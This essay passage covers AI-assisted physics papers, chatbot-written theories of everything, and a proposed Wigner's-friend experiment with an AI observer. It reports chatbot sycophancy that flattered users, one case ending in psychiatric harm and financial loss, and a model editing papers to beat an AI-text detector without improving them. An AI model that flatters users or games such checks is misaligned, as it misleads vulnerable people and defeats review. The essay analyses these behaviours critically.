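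The audit supports the conclusion that the paper does not establish a theory of quantum gravity. Even if the agents had misjudged seven of the 20 obstacles they counted as unsolved, 13 would remain, and a complete theory has to deal with every one that applies to it. The audit cannot show that the theory is wrong, because an obstacle that the paper ignores may still have a solution. The agents may also share errors, as the models that reviewed Hsu's paper did, and asking them to look for unsolved problems encourages them to find some.

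A score of one in 21 also means little without a comparison. Most papers on quantum gravity address only one or two problems, and a good one might score no better. Oppenheim could give the agents several respected papers from loop quantum gravity, and some on his own theory, without telling them which was which. If those papers scored equally badly, the score would reflect the state of the field more than the quality of this paper. Even then, the score would count against a claim to have a complete theory.

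### How others responded

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, shared the paper. In his post, Altman praised Chandrasekaran's courage and his early belief that OpenAI's models could solve the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, but he did not assess the physics.

In *Czy AI znalazło rozwiązanie?*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, Peter Woit called the paper worthless and a publicity stunt by OpenAI. He said he had looked at thousands of papers with similar claims about quantum gravity, and none had held up. He thought this one differed only because a machine had written it and a company with a history of misleading claims about physics had paid for it. A record like that is a good reason to start out sceptical, but it does not show where this paper is wrong. Woit's claim that a machine wrote the paper also goes further than the acknowledgements,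 which credit Astra only with help on several calculations and proofs.

Hontas Farmer objected that the paper contains no testable hypotheses and overlaps with many ideas that others have already published. She is right about testability. The paper predicts that the corner's area can take only certain values, but nobody knows how to measure such an area precisely enough to check this. Most work on quantum gravity is also untestable, which is a reason to withhold belief from all such work, whether a person or an AI produced it.

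Nirmalya Kajuri was more sympathetic. He said that the amount of material in the paper would once have taken years to produce and now presumably took months. He worried that unequal access to tokens would make science less equal. He thought that without AI the paper would have attracted less publicity and less hostile criticism. He called the paper an interesting project and suggested waiting to see what the next 400 million tokens produce.

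Much of the sceptical coverage relied on one person, Oppenheim. The Russian technology article *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* summarized the paper clearly, but its objections were Oppenheim's, including his count of 21 obstacles. The same criticism repeated in several outlets does not amount to several independent assessments.

### Tests agreed in advance

Oppenheim expects many more papers of this kind and thinks the next may be harder to see through. Because physics has no equivalent of Lean, he wants physicists to agree on tests that any candidate theory should pass, such as the microstate count, diffeomorphism invariance and the classical limit. *How to train your slop cannon*, which he wrote with Tobias Osborne and Danielle Loader, describes some ways to separate real results from slop. It is available from the Open Science Ledger project on GitHub.

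He also asks researchers in every approach to quantum gravity to publish a list of the obstacles their approach faces, as he has done for his postquantum theory. Such lists would record what specialists know but seldom write down, so an outsider such as Craig could learn why they had abandoned an approach. Publishing the lists in advance would also be fairer to authors, because a critic could not invent a new requirement after seeing the result.

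Public lists would also help the people who generate papers. An LLM given such a list can write a confident paragraph about every obstacle on it, and a later audit would find that all of them had been mentioned. Each entry should therefore require something that a reader can check. "Address the ordering of operators" can be answered with another paragraph of prose, whereas "Write down the Hamiltonian and prove that it is a well-defined operator" requires a proof, which a specialist can check for gaps.

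## Theories of everything written with chatbots

Chandrasekaran had the training to judge much of what Astra gave him, and specialists could argue about the result. Other people now write theories of everything with no training in physics and only a chatbot to help them. By September 2025 this was common enough that eggsyntax, a member of the online forum LessWrong, published a self-test for them, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025). eggsyntax writes that far more people have fooled themselves in this way than have made real discoveries.

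### How a conversation turns into a theory

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. This encourages sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users and flatter them. A chatbot's earlier replies also stay in the conversation and influence later ones, so if the first few call an idea original, the next are likely to build on it. The user supplies hunches and the chatbot returns them as definitions, equations and code, which the user can't check.

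David Elliman, who has built software for auditing theories written with chatbots, describes a mutual-confirmation loop in which the user wants the theory to succeed, the chatbot favors answers the user will approve of, and neither compares the theory with anything outside the conversation. He considers theories of everything the most dangerous case because a chatbot can make the mathematics consistent, and the decisive experiment may be decades away or impossible.

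Invented terms make the problem harder to see. Suppose a chatbot proposes that the energy of a particle at rest is

E = mc² + κR

where R is the particle's "recursive depth" and κ is a new constant. If κ has units of energy and R is a pure number, the units match, and the equation looks like physics. But the theory gives no way to measure R. If the energy turns out to be exactly mc², R must have been zero, and if it is higher, κR makes up the difference. The equation fits any result, so it predicts nothing. Some theories have cruder faults. eggsyntax has seen posts that add together quantities with completely different units.

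### One man's experience

AFP's *'I applied to be pope'* (2026) profiles Tom Millar, a former prison officer in Sudbury, Canada. He began using ChatGPT in 2024 to write letters for a compensation case about post-traumatic stress from his work. In April 2025 he asked it about the speed of light. He recalls that it replied, "Nobody's ever thought of things this way."

Within weeks, with the chatbot's help and praise, Millar had submitted dozens of papers on black holes, neutrinos and the Big Bang to scientific journals. He also produced a nearly 400-page book that set out a unified model of the universe. He spent up to 16 hours a day talking to ChatGPT and became isolated when nobody else took an interest. Doctors twice admitted him to a psychiatric ward against his will, and his wife left him. He has lost his savings and suffers from depression.

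The product was part of the cause. OpenAI released an update in April 2025 and withdrew it within weeks because it flattered users too much. The company told AFP that, according to its internal data, GPT-5 reduced the rate of undesirable responses on mental health by 65 to 80%. Millar disliked the less flattering model and found a way to return to the old one. About a month after his wife left, he read a news article about another Canadian with a similar experience and began to have doubts.

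Researchers have not settled on a name for delusions linked to chatbot use, though a study in *Lancet Psychiatry* recommends "AI-associated delusions". Most people who write a mistaken theory with a chatbot are probably not ill, but have received a lot of encouragement and no competent criticism.

### A self-test for authors

eggsyntax lists several warning signs. The chatbot has confirmed the breakthrough in a conversation of more than eight turns, or with its memory of earlier conversations switched on. The author has never published peer-reviewed work in the field. The theory combines several fields and uses words such as "recursive", "fractal", "quantum" and "coherence". The chatbot may praise the author's brilliance, or treat the author's doubts as further evidence that the theory is right. None of this shows that a theory is wrong, but it is a good reason to take the test.

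In step 1, the author gives a written summary to a leading model that has never seen the theory, with memory and personalization off. In the recommended prompt, the author asks whether the project is valid and new, whether the mathematics is correct, and whether this is real research or a case of someone being fooled. The author also asks for the probability of each of several hypotheses. The prompt leaves out whose work it is, because models tend to validate work that users present as their own. The author should decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer, and should not take any criticism back to the original chatbot, which may explain it away.

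A fresh model has no history of agreeing with the author, and it has a fair chance of noticing mismatched units, undefined terms or a conflict with a famous experiment. It can still miss a subtle error, as the models that reviewed Hsu's paper did. It can also still flatter the author. One reader tried the prompt on a deliberately dubious essay, which claimed that ageing extends lifespan, and Gemini 2.5 Pro praised it. GPT-5 Thinking was more critical, and Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the reader's opinion. Those models are now more than a year old, but a newer one is still worth testing on a bad theory before anyone relies on it.

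Another reader raised the opposite problem, that an LLM may underrate ideas that sound foolish to everyone, as some real breakthroughs did at first, while overrating ideas that sound clever to a layperson.

Step 2 asks for a specific, quantitative hypothesis and an experiment that could refute it. The author publishes the prediction and the planned analysis before running the experiment. The equation with "recursive depth" would fail here, because its author could not say which result would count against it. A precise theory would also fail if its prediction turned out to be wrong. But an experiment can't expose a gap in the derivation if the prediction is right, and many claims about quantum gravity can't feasibly be tested. eggsyntax suggests narrowing a hypothesis that is too expensive to test, but the narrower version may leave the main claim untested.

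In a reply to the post, Charlie Steiner called step 2 its weakest part. Scientists also do observational studies, build instruments and find simpler theories that make the same predictions as existing ones, and much of that work would fail step 2. Another reader noted that people earn doctorates in theoretical physics without making a falsifiable prediction. Steiner preferred to ask whether authors know the state of the art and have worked hard to make their idea useful to other scientists. eggsyntax agreed with most of this but worried that people who had fooled themselves would use any exception as an excuse. Allowing no exceptions is sensible in a short warning to amateurs, but failing step 2 then doesn't show that a theory is wrong.

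In step 3, the author writes the shortest and clearest version possible, links to the evidence and politely asks people for feedback. A specialist may catch what the models missed, including that somebody published the idea years ago. This works only if a competent person replies. A result can also be correct and new but of no interest. One reader gave the example of a theory that a particular classroom contains 20 people, which is testable and probably absent from the literature. eggsyntax left importance out of the test because it is harder to judge objectively than validity or novelty.

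### What a chatbot's praise is worth

Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 10,000 such theories is right, and that a model praises 90% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 theories, the model would on average praise 0.9 right ones and about 7,999 wrong ones. The chance that a praised theory is right is

0.9 / (0.9 + 7,999.2) ≈ 1/8,900

If a theory has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, and a chatbot praises 90% of right theories and 80% of wrong ones, its praise tells the author almost nothing. The praise multiplies the odds that the theory is right by only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, which raises the chance to about 1 in 8,900. Ten independent rounds of praise would raise it only to about 1 in 3,100, and ten rounds in one conversation are far from independent.

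A stricter reviewer would help much more. If a reviewer still approved 90% of correct theories but only 1% of wrong ones, its approval would raise the chance that a theory is correct to about 1 in 112. Approval from a second, equally strict reviewer would raise it to about 45% if the two reviewers' mistakes were unrelated, but two chatbots are unlikely to be that independent.

The prior probability that a claim is correct also matters, and it depends on the claim. A small calculation within general relativity starts with a far better chance of being right than a new unified theory, which has to replace or extend laws that have passed a very large number of tests. Someone else can also redo the calculation.

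### Writing to the wrong expert

After von Hippel wrote about Claude's nine-loop calculation, strangers began sending him their own AI-assisted discoveries. He replied on his blog, 4 gravitons, with *Showing Me Your Amateur Breakthrough Is Evidence That It's Wrong* (2026). He argues that physicists specialize so narrowly that only a few people can properly judge any given idea, and that anyone who reads the papers on a subject knows who those people are, because they wrote the papers. Von Hippel, now a journalist, was the right reader for only a small range of ideas even when he was a physicist. People who write to him about quantum gravity have therefore probably not read the field's papers, which makes them more likely to have convinced themselves of something that makes no sense.

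Emailing the wrong expert is evidence that the sender's theory is wrong. Suppose that 10% of people with a right theory would write to the wrong expert, and 70% of people with a wrong one. Such an email would then lower the odds that the theory is right from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 70,000. But the choice of expert is evidence about the sender's knowledge, and only indirectly about the theory, so it no longer matters once a specialist has checked the derivation. It may also become weaker evidence, because a chatbot can name the right specialists for someone who has read none of their papers.

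### The correct outsider

Filters based on the author's background can also reject good work. Retraction Watch's *A composer published a paper on theoretical physics* (2026) describes Brandon Yates, a self-taught composer from Las Vegas. After watching lectures by the physicist Eric Poisson, he wrote a computer algebra program to study how two spacetimes can join across a thin shell. He found a result he thought was new, and the *International Journal of Geometric Methods in Modern Physics* published it in June 2026. He says the referees asked only for changes in presentation.

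The next day, a physicist wrote to the journal that Yates had no scientific education and that the technical paper was therefore probably the product of an AI. Retraction Watch reports no mathematical objection from him. Yates said he had used AI for phrasing, typesetting and help with a checking script, and that the journal's rules allow this. Francesco Bajardi, an editor of the journal, called Yates's lack of scientific background suspicious but said there was no certain proof of improper use, and the journal stopped investigating. Poisson saw no sign of major AI involvement and nothing objectionable in the paper, which he judged a straightforward exercise without much novelty.

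Poisson's opinion carries more weight than the complaint because it addresses the work itself. Yates had made a modest claim within an accepted theory, so his case is little evidence of how often an untrained author finds a new fundamental law. One commenter on the article suggested that Yates give a talk and answer experts' questions at a blackboard, which would test his understanding. Another, who claimed to work in a similar field, replied that nobody would invite him because nobody has time.

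Physicists use crude filters mainly to save time. If a careful reading takes five hours, one physicist would need nearly thirty years of full-time work to read 10,000 theories. Rejecting every untrained author takes no time but, on the invented figures above, loses the one right theory. The stricter reviewer described earlier would leave about 100 theories to read, or roughly 500 hours of work, and would have a 90% chance of keeping the right one. Such a reviewer would be very valuable to outsiders, but nobody has shown that an LLM can filter theories of everything this well.

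### Rules for a flood of papers

Most physicists post their papers on arXiv, a free server, before peer review. Volunteer moderators look at submissions but do not referee them. According to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support requests.

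Since 1 October, arXiv has limited authors in every subject to two submissions a month each, as 闻乐 (2026) reported for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Rejected papers count towards the limit, and an author can have at most three submissions in progress at once. Boboris calls the policy a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. It would slow down someone who writes dozens of papers in a few weeks, but it doesn't affect someone with a single wrong theory. It also delays a physicist who has three sound results to submit in the same month.

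arXiv also penalizes carelessness. Authors may use AI, but they are responsible for everything in their papers. CERN Courier (2026) quotes arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, as saying that a suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". References to nonexistent papers would qualify, as would a leftover chatbot instruction to fill in the real numbers. ETV Bharat (2026) reports that a moderator flags the paper, a section chair confirms the evidence, and the author can appeal. A first offence brings a one-year suspension, after which a peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept the author's papers before arXiv will post them. First-time authors also need an endorsement from an established researcher.

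An invented reference is good evidence that nobody checked the paper, and a moderator can confirm that a reference is invented without understanding the physics. The ban's high threshold protects people whose style merely looks artificial. But an author who checks the references and deletes the stray notes can still post a false theorem. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

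Yates's journal allows limited help from AI, but its editors have to rely largely on what authors tell them. Bajardi could neither prove that an AI had written the paper nor rule it out. Even if Bajardi had known, the journal would still have had to determine whether the result was correct.

### Who wrote it and whether it is right

Software can look for patterns typical of AI-written papers. *Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces SciSlopBench, a benchmark that pairs 390 AI-generated papers with human-written papers on similar problems and tests whether a program can pick out the AI paper in each pair. Guessing would be right half the time. Binoculars, a detector that measures how predictable the wording is, was right 68.7% of the time, and the paper's own score was right 85.9% of the time.

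Oh and colleagues' score combines six measures of how a paper fits together:

- how many of its sections, tables and figures no other section refers to
- how much later sections repeat earlier ones
- whether the main claims in the introduction have any reasoning leading up to them
- whether the paper compares the works it cites or just lists them
- whether diagrams of the method contain irrelevant details
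- whether a paper with tables of results also shows a concrete example

The first measure alone picked out the AI paper 90.5% of the time, better than all six combined.

A moderator has a harder task, because submissions don't arrive in pairs with one known to be artificial. When Oh and colleagues set the threshold so that the combined score wrongly flagged only 5% of human papers, it caught 27% of the AI papers. If arXiv used the score on 40,000 submissions, of which 4,000 were entirely AI-generated (an invented figure), it would flag about 1,090 AI papers and 1,800 human ones, so roughly 62% of the flagged papers would be human-written.

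The score partly measures quality. Every human paper in the benchmark had been good enough for a leading venue, so some of the difference between human and AI papers' scores may reflect the difference between strong and weak papers. Oh and colleagues also applied the score to submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, from 2017 to 2025. It distinguished rejected from accepted papers better than chance in every year, including those before ChatGPT. Papers that reviewers rated low scored more like AI papers.

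But none of the six measures checks a derivation. A paper could refer to every table, compare all its sources and still have a wrong sign in its main equation. Most of the benchmark papers are in computer science, so the results may not carry over to theoretical physics. Authors can also manipulate the score. When Oh and colleagues told a model which patterns to remove, its edits raised the scores without improving the reasoning. In one paper it cut a repeated sentence along with the four citations it contained, and in another it scattered cross-references through the conclusion.

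Even knowing exactly who wrote a paper would not show whether it is correct. Judging by authorship would have counted against the proof of the gluon formula, which is correct, and in favour of the 2006 paper on two Higgs fields, whose main theorem was false. Authorship is a reasonable guide to which papers need a closer look when moderators are short of time, but a person or program has to examine the claim itself to find an error.

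### Treating every justification as untrusted

Elliman's software, ptms, is a truth-maintenance system, which examines the support for each claim by recording the other claims it depends on. Suppose claim A sets the value of a constant, claim B uses it to calculate a particle's mass, and claim C uses that mass to explain dark matter. If the author withdraws A, the system marks B and C as unsupported. A chatbot working from old files might go on using C for months.

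ptms gives no credit to a justification from an AI until the justification is tied to something a computer can check. A claim may cite a script, which has to run and pass its own test. A cross-reference has to lead to something that exists. When the author retires a claim, the system searches for every place where it survives. Elliman tried ptms on six months of AI-assisted work on a theory of everything, with about 250 claims and 120 scripts. It caught retractions that had not reached the rest of the text, claims whose evidence had got worse, and claims that rested on abandoned ones.

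It also caught tempting numerical coincidences, which are a common trap in this kind of work. The fine-structure constant sets the strength of electromagnetism, and its inverse is about 137.035999. The formula

4π³ + π² + π = 137.036304…

comes within about two parts in a million, which can look like a discovery. But the measured value is so precise that the difference is more than 10,000 times the experimental uncertainty. There is also no physical reason for these powers of π, and a chatbot can try thousands of such combinations until one comes close.

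A script's passing result is only as reliable as its test, and the same chatbot may have written both the script and the claim. A person still has to read the scripts, though 120 short programs are easier to audit than a 400-page book. Elliman himself says that the system enforces consistency, not truth, and that only a successful prediction can close the gap between the two. The equation with "recursive depth" could pass every check in ptms, because it is consistent with any measurement.

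## An AI as the observer in a test of quantum interpretations

Bohmian mechanics and many-worlds are far more precise than the equation with "recursive depth", but physicists can't test them against each other. AI could be relevant to this dispute as a participant in an experiment. Several physicists have proposed running an artificial mind on a quantum computer, letting it observe something, and then undoing the observation. The result could show that several popular beliefs about observation cannot all be true, though it would not show which interpretation is right.

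### Wigner's friend

In 1961 Eugene Wigner imagined a friend in a sealed laboratory, watching a quantum object that may or may not produce a flash. The friend sees either a flash or no flash. Wigner, outside, applies the Schrödinger equation to the whole laboratory and gets

α|flash⟩|friend saw a flash⟩ + β|no flash⟩|friend saw none⟩

Wigner's thought experiment poses the measurement problem with a person in place of the measuring device. Wigner found the result absurd because it implied that his friend was "in a state of suspended animation" until someone asked what he had seen. Wigner concluded that conscious beings do not obey the linear equations of quantum mechanics.

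In principle, Wigner could test this by running everything in the laboratory backwards. This would recover the object's original state if the superposition is real, but not if the friend's observation had collapsed it, because part of the state would have been lost. To do this, he would have to isolate the laboratory perfectly and control every particle in it, including those in his friend's brain.

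### Deutsch's artificial observer

David Deutsch, one of the founders of quantum computing, suggested a way around this in 1985. He expected that machines would eventually think as well as people, and thought that one of them would agree to take part. Its designers would know exactly how it worked, so they could reverse its operation.

In Deutsch's version, the machine measures a qubit in a superposition of 0 and 1. It then writes a note certifying that it has exactly one of the two values in mind, without revealing which. The note is the same in both branches, so it can survive while the experimenters reverse everything else. An interference measurement on the qubit then shows that both values were present. Deutsch argued that the machine would have to infer that two copies of itself had existed and then merged, and that many-worlds was the only viable interpretation.

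That conclusion is too strong. Interference would count against Wigner's idea that observation causes collapse, but Bohmian mechanics predicts it too. In Bohm's theory, the wave function has both branches, while the machine's particles occupy only one.

In *A “thoughtful” Local Friendliness no-go theorem* (2022), Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Rieffel also doubt that the note would be useful. A mind thinking about 0 would probably not write exactly the same text as one thinking about 1, and even an extra comma in one branch would reveal the value and spoil the reversal. To avoid this, the machine would have to commit beforehand to producing a fixed message at a fixed time, so the message would be no evidence of what it had thought.

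### The Local Friendliness theorem

In 2020 Kok-Wei Bong and colleagues, building on work by Časlav Brukner, combined Wigner's friend with a Bell test. They called their assumptions Local Friendliness. In a later formulation there are two:

- **Absoluteness of observed events.** When someone observes a result, that result is a single fact for everyone.
- **Local Agency.** A freely chosen experimental setting is uncorrelated with any relevant event outside its future light cone, the set of events that a light signal from the choice could reach.

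The original version split Local Agency into locality and the rejection of superdeterminism.

The simplest arrangement has one friend, Charlie. He and Bob each receive one particle of an entangled pair. Charlie always makes the same measurement and sees +1 or −1. Outside his laboratory, Alice chooses at random between asking Charlie what he saw and recording his answer as her own result, or reversing his measurement and measuring his particle herself in a different way. Bob, far away, chooses between two ordinary measurements. Call Alice's options a (ask) and a′ (reverse), and Bob's b and b′. The CHSH quantity is again

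S = E(a,b) + E(a,b′) + E(a′,b) − E(a′,b′)

Consider only the runs in which Charlie saw +1. Let m and m′ be Bob's average results in those runs for his two settings, and let n be Alice's average when she reverses the measurement. When she asks, she always records +1, so the first two terms are m and m′. The other two terms have limits, because two results cannot always agree if their averages differ:

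E(a′,b) ≤ 1 − |n − m|

−E(a′,b′) ≤ 1 − |n + m′|

Together these two terms contribute at most 2 − |m + m′|, whatever n is, so adding m + m′ gives at most 2. For example, if m and m′ are both 0.5, the first two terms contribute 1 and the last two can contribute at most 1. The runs in which Charlie saw −1 have the same limit, so S cannot exceed 2 overall.

The absoluteness assumption lets us sort the reversed runs by what Charlie saw, even though no record of it remains. Local Agency ensures that Alice's choice affects neither how often Charlie sees +1 nor Bob's averages in those runs, and that n does not depend on Bob's choice.

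Quantum mechanics predicts a violation if Charlie's laboratory obeys the Schrödinger equation. Asking Charlie gives the same statistics as measuring his particle directly, and reversing his measurement restores the entangled pair. The experiment then has the same four averages as an ordinary Bell test, so S can reach 2.83.

The inequality resembles Bell's, but the argument doesn't require Bell's assumption that hidden variables account for the correlations between distant results. A physicist who denies that the correlations need such an explanation can accept the outcome of an ordinary Bell test and still believe in absolute results and Local Agency. A violation with a genuine observer as Charlie would rule out that position.

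The two theorems also differ mathematically when each side has three measurement settings. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) explains that some correlations then violate a Bell inequality but remain compatible with Local Friendliness. Neither theorem assumes quantum mechanics, so a violation would also constrain any theory that replaced it.

### A photon as the friend

Bong and colleagues tested their inequalities with photons. The "friend" was a photon's path, and the property it measured was the same photon's polarization. A polarizing beam splitter sends the two polarizations along different paths, so the path carries information about the polarization. Bringing the paths back together undoes this "observation". The experiment violated the inequalities, one of them even with about 20% noise.

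Few people would say that a photon's path observes anything. It keeps a record only in the sense that it is correlated with something else, and it cannot think about the result or use it. A defender of Local Friendliness can therefore reply that no observed event occurred in the laboratory, so the absoluteness assumption does not apply. Relational quantum mechanics, an interpretation in which facts hold only relative to particular physical systems, counts any suitable interaction as an observation. On that definition, the photon experiment already refutes Local Friendliness, apart from the usual loopholes. For those who reject the definition, the experiment shows that the quantum predictions hold when the "friend" is a photon's path.

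### The "thoughtful" version

Bong and colleagues had left open what counts as an observer. Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Rieffel therefore wrote a new theorem about thoughts, which they considered easier to identify than consciousness. It shows that six assumptions cannot all be true. The first four are metaphysical and the last two are technological:

1. **Local Agency.** This is the same assumption as before.
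2. **Physical Supervenience.** Every thought depends on physical events in a brain or processor, so it has a location in space and time.
3. **Ego Absolutism.** My communicable thoughts are real without qualification. They are not real only for me, or only in one branch of the world.
4. **Friendliness.** If a system displays independent cognitive ability at least equal to mine, the thoughts it communicates are as real as mine.
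5. **Human-Level Artificial Intelligence.** A digital computer can run a program with human-level intelligence.
6. **Universal Quantum Computing.** Very large and very fast quantum computers are physically possible.

Assumptions 2 to 4 together replace the absoluteness assumption. If an AI displays human-level intelligence and reports a thought, Friendliness implies that the thought is as real as the reader's own, and Ego Absolutism then implies that it is absolutely real. Physical Supervenience places the thought in the computer, so Local Agency applies to it and the same inequality follows.

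Friendliness does not require the AI to be conscious. Cavalcanti explains in Scientific American's *Can AI Save Schrödinger's Cat?* that no test could establish whether a computer, or even another person, is conscious. He adds that it would be much harder to deny that a capable AI is intelligent.

### One run of the experiment

Wiseman and colleagues call their imagined AI QUALL-E. People first talk to it until they are satisfied that it is as intelligent as they are. During these conversations the quantum computer works like an ordinary one, without large superpositions. QUALL-E must also understand the experiment and agree to take part.

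A source then creates two entangled qubits and sends one to QUALL-E and the other to Bob. QUALL-E observes its qubit, thinks about the value and sends Alice a message m. A qubit with the value 0 leads to one thought and message, and a qubit with the value 1 leads to another. By linearity, a qubit in a superposition leads to

α|0⟩|QUALL-E thinks 0⟩|m₀⟩ + β|1⟩|QUALL-E thinks 1⟩|m₁⟩

If Alice chooses to ask, she reads the message and records the value. Otherwise she sends it back unread and has the computer run backwards. QUALL-E's thought and message disappear, the qubit returns to its original state, and QUALL-E passes it to Alice, who measures it in a different way. Bob makes one of his two measurements. After many runs, Alice and Bob compare results and calculate S.

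Alice must return the message because any remaining copy of the value would prevent a violation. With the polarizer angles from the earlier Bell test, each of the four terms contributes 0.707 to S. A single remaining copy would reduce the two terms from the reversed runs to zero, lowering S from 2.83 to 1.41.

If the observation takes about a second, Bob must be roughly a light-second away, nearly as far as the Moon, so that no signal can link his choice to what QUALL-E thinks. Bob and Alice must also think about their own results, because the four metaphysical assumptions guarantee the reality of thoughts but not of detector clicks.

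### What each approach would give up

Wiseman and colleagues match each of the six assumptions with an approach to quantum theory that clearly rejects it. The table extends their list to both possible results, assuming that QUALL-E exists and the equipment works.

| Approach | If the inequality were violated | If the inequality held |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden variables, such as Bohmian mechanics | Gives up Local Agency | Its prediction was wrong |
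| Single-mind version of many-worlds | Gives up Physical Supervenience | Its prediction was wrong |
| Relativist interpretations (standard many-worlds, QBism, relational quantum mechanics) | Gives up Ego Absolutism | Its prediction was wrong |
| Spontaneous collapse | Gives up Friendliness | Its prediction was wrong, at least in the usual models |
| Roger Penrose's approach | QUALL-E's intelligence already contradicts it | QUALL-E's intelligence already contradicts it |
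| Thinking causes collapse | Its prediction was wrong | Its prediction was right |

The single-mind version, which David Albert and Barry Loewer proposed without much conviction, adds a nonphysical mind to the many branches. Penrose holds that human intelligence depends on a physical process that no algorithm can reproduce, so he would not expect a digital computer to reach human-level intelligence. David Chalmers and Kelvin McQueen developed the idea that consciousness causes collapse into an explicit model, in which a computer could not stay in a superposition of different thoughts.

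The entry for spontaneous collapse follows from the quantum computer's error correction. These theories exist to prevent superpositions of large objects, but a quantum computer constantly corrects random errors and would correct occasional collapses in the same way. QUALL-E would therefore remain in a superposition, and nothing physical would correspond to one thought rather than the other. A human brain has no such correction, so a collapse theorist has a physical reason to treat its thoughts differently.

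A violation could not distinguish between Bohmian mechanics, many-worlds, QBism, relational quantum mechanics and the usual collapse theories, because they all predict it. It also could not distinguish any of them from a Copenhagen view in which the whole computer is a quantum system and observes nothing. Someone who thought Bohm's theory twice as likely as many-worlds beforehand should still think so afterwards. The violation would count against the theory that thinking causes collapse, provided that QUALL-E's processing is thinking in the theory's sense.

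It would also challenge physicists who say that quantum theory needs no interpretation. They would have to reject one of the four metaphysical assumptions, and explaining which one would already be a step towards an interpretation. Renato Renner, a physicist at ETH Zurich, told Scientific American that he would probably give up absolute events. He compares events to velocity, which differs between observers in relative motion. Relativity has an exact rule for converting one observer's velocities into another's, but Renner says that physicists have almost no idea what the corresponding rule for quantum events would be. Cavalcanti (2020) argues in *The view from a Wigner bubble* that if events are not absolute, the events that the friend observes would not be events for Wigner at all.

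Wiseman thinks the inequality is unlikely to hold, but he considers this by far the most interesting outcome, because it would mean that the laws of physics are not what physicists think. But ordinary noise could also make the inequality hold. Before attributing the result to thought, the experimenters would have to show that the same computer could reverse an equally large calculation that involved no thinking. If only the thinking program could not be reversed, that would be strong evidence for something like Wigner's original idea.

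### How large a quantum computer would it take?

Wiseman and colleagues estimate the cost from published figures for the human brain. They assume that human-level AI needs about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second, or 10¹⁹ elementary logic operations. To be reversible, a computer must not discard information, so in the simplest design it needs about one extra bit for each of these operations. With further allowances for moving data around, this comes to

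- 3 × 10¹⁹ logical qubits, meaning qubits protected by error correction, each of which may require about 1,000 physical qubits
- 10¹⁴ successive steps for one second of human thought
- about 189 microseconds per step

Multiplying the last two figures gives 1.9 × 10¹⁰ seconds, so QUALL-E would need almost 600 years for a thought that takes a person one second. At that speed, Bob would have to be hundreds of light-years away.

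Better hardware and error correction might make the computer 10,000 to a million times faster. Designing it around the structure of the AI program might add another factor of 1,000 to 10,000, by reducing the extra work of making the program reversible and moving data around. QUALL-E would run at about human speed at the high end of both ranges, but would still need about half an hour at the low end. A smaller program could close most of that gap, and Wiseman and colleagues note that GPT-3 needed only about 10¹² operations per second to write at human speed. If human-level AI needs more than they assumed, the experiment will take longer to become feasible.

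These are rough upper bounds that depend on guesses about a program nobody has written. *Towards violations of Local Friendliness with quantum computers* (Zeng, Labib and Russo, 2024) still used the same figures as the long-term target. AI has improved greatly since 2022, but according to *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers* (Laux and Cavalcanti, 2026), quantum computers lag far behind what the experiment needs. Rieffel expects the experiment to be decades away and suggests that simulating something like a nematode worm might be a useful intermediate step.

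### Friends between a photon and a mind

Two groups have already put small systems in the friend's place on quantum computers. Zeng and colleagues used a quantity called the branch factor to measure how much a friend resembles an observer. It is high when the friend's two possible states are easy to tell apart but hard to make interfere. Suppose the friend consists of n qubits that are either all 0 or all 1. Checking a single qubit reveals which state the friend is in, but turning one state into the other means flipping all n, so the branch factor is n − 1. The photon's path has a branch factor of 0. On a Quantinuum processor, Zeng and colleagues found a violation with a 17-qubit friend, which has a branch factor of 16.

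Experiments with a larger branch factor test whether quantum mechanics still holds for more complicated superpositions. If violations stopped above some value, that would suggest a collapse process, though the experimenters would first have to rule out noise. But the branch factor is a poor measure of thought, because a row of 10¹⁹ identical qubits would have a branch factor of about 10¹⁹ even though it doesn't think.

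Laux and Cavalcanti instead gave the friend simple abilities. Their "reflex agent" records a result and uses it to switch a device on or off. The "guessing agent" uses one result to predict the next, and the "betting agent" uses it to decide how much to stake on the next. Tests with all three agents on an IBM quantum processor violated the inequality. The agents do not reason, since the experimenters calculated the betting strategy in advance and the circuit only carries it out. Still, anyone who says an observer must be able to act on its observations has to explain why these circuits don't qualify.

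Neither experiment closed the loopholes. In particular, the friend and Bob's qubit were too close together to rule out a signal between them. Zeng and colleagues suggest fixing this by connecting two distant quantum computers.

### Does the AI's report count as an observation?

Even if QUALL-E existed, physicists could disagree about whether it had observed anything. Its message alone would not show that it had, because checking a photon's path also yields the right answer. The case for treating QUALL-E as an observer would rest on the earlier conversations and on the Friendliness assumption.

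Wiseman and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that people readily accept that strangers they know only through text messages have thoughts. But people talk to QUALL-E only while its computer is working normally. During the experiment, nobody can question it about its result without disturbing the superposition, so researchers have to assume that it keeps thinking in the same way.

Jeffrey Bub, a philosopher of physics at the University of Maryland, expects the inequality to be violated and would reject Friendliness. The Copenhagen interpretation makes a cut between the quantum system and the observer, and the computer is on the quantum system's side. This position is consistent, but Copenhagen has no agreed rule for where the cut belongs. Without one, a physicist could exclude any friend whose result was inconvenient. Spontaneous collapse theories do better because they identify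 a physical difference between the computer and a brain.

Another possible criterion for an observation is the number of copies of its result. In everyday life, an observation leaves traces in air, light and surrounding objects, which many people can check. *Emergence of Classicality in Wigner's Friend Scenarios* (2025) finds that the inequalities cannot be violated if the friend's measurement spreads its result through the environment in this way. Anyone who requires such copies for an observation would therefore say that QUALL-E never makes one. But by that criterion, a person in a perfectly isolated room would not make one either, which most people would find hard to accept.

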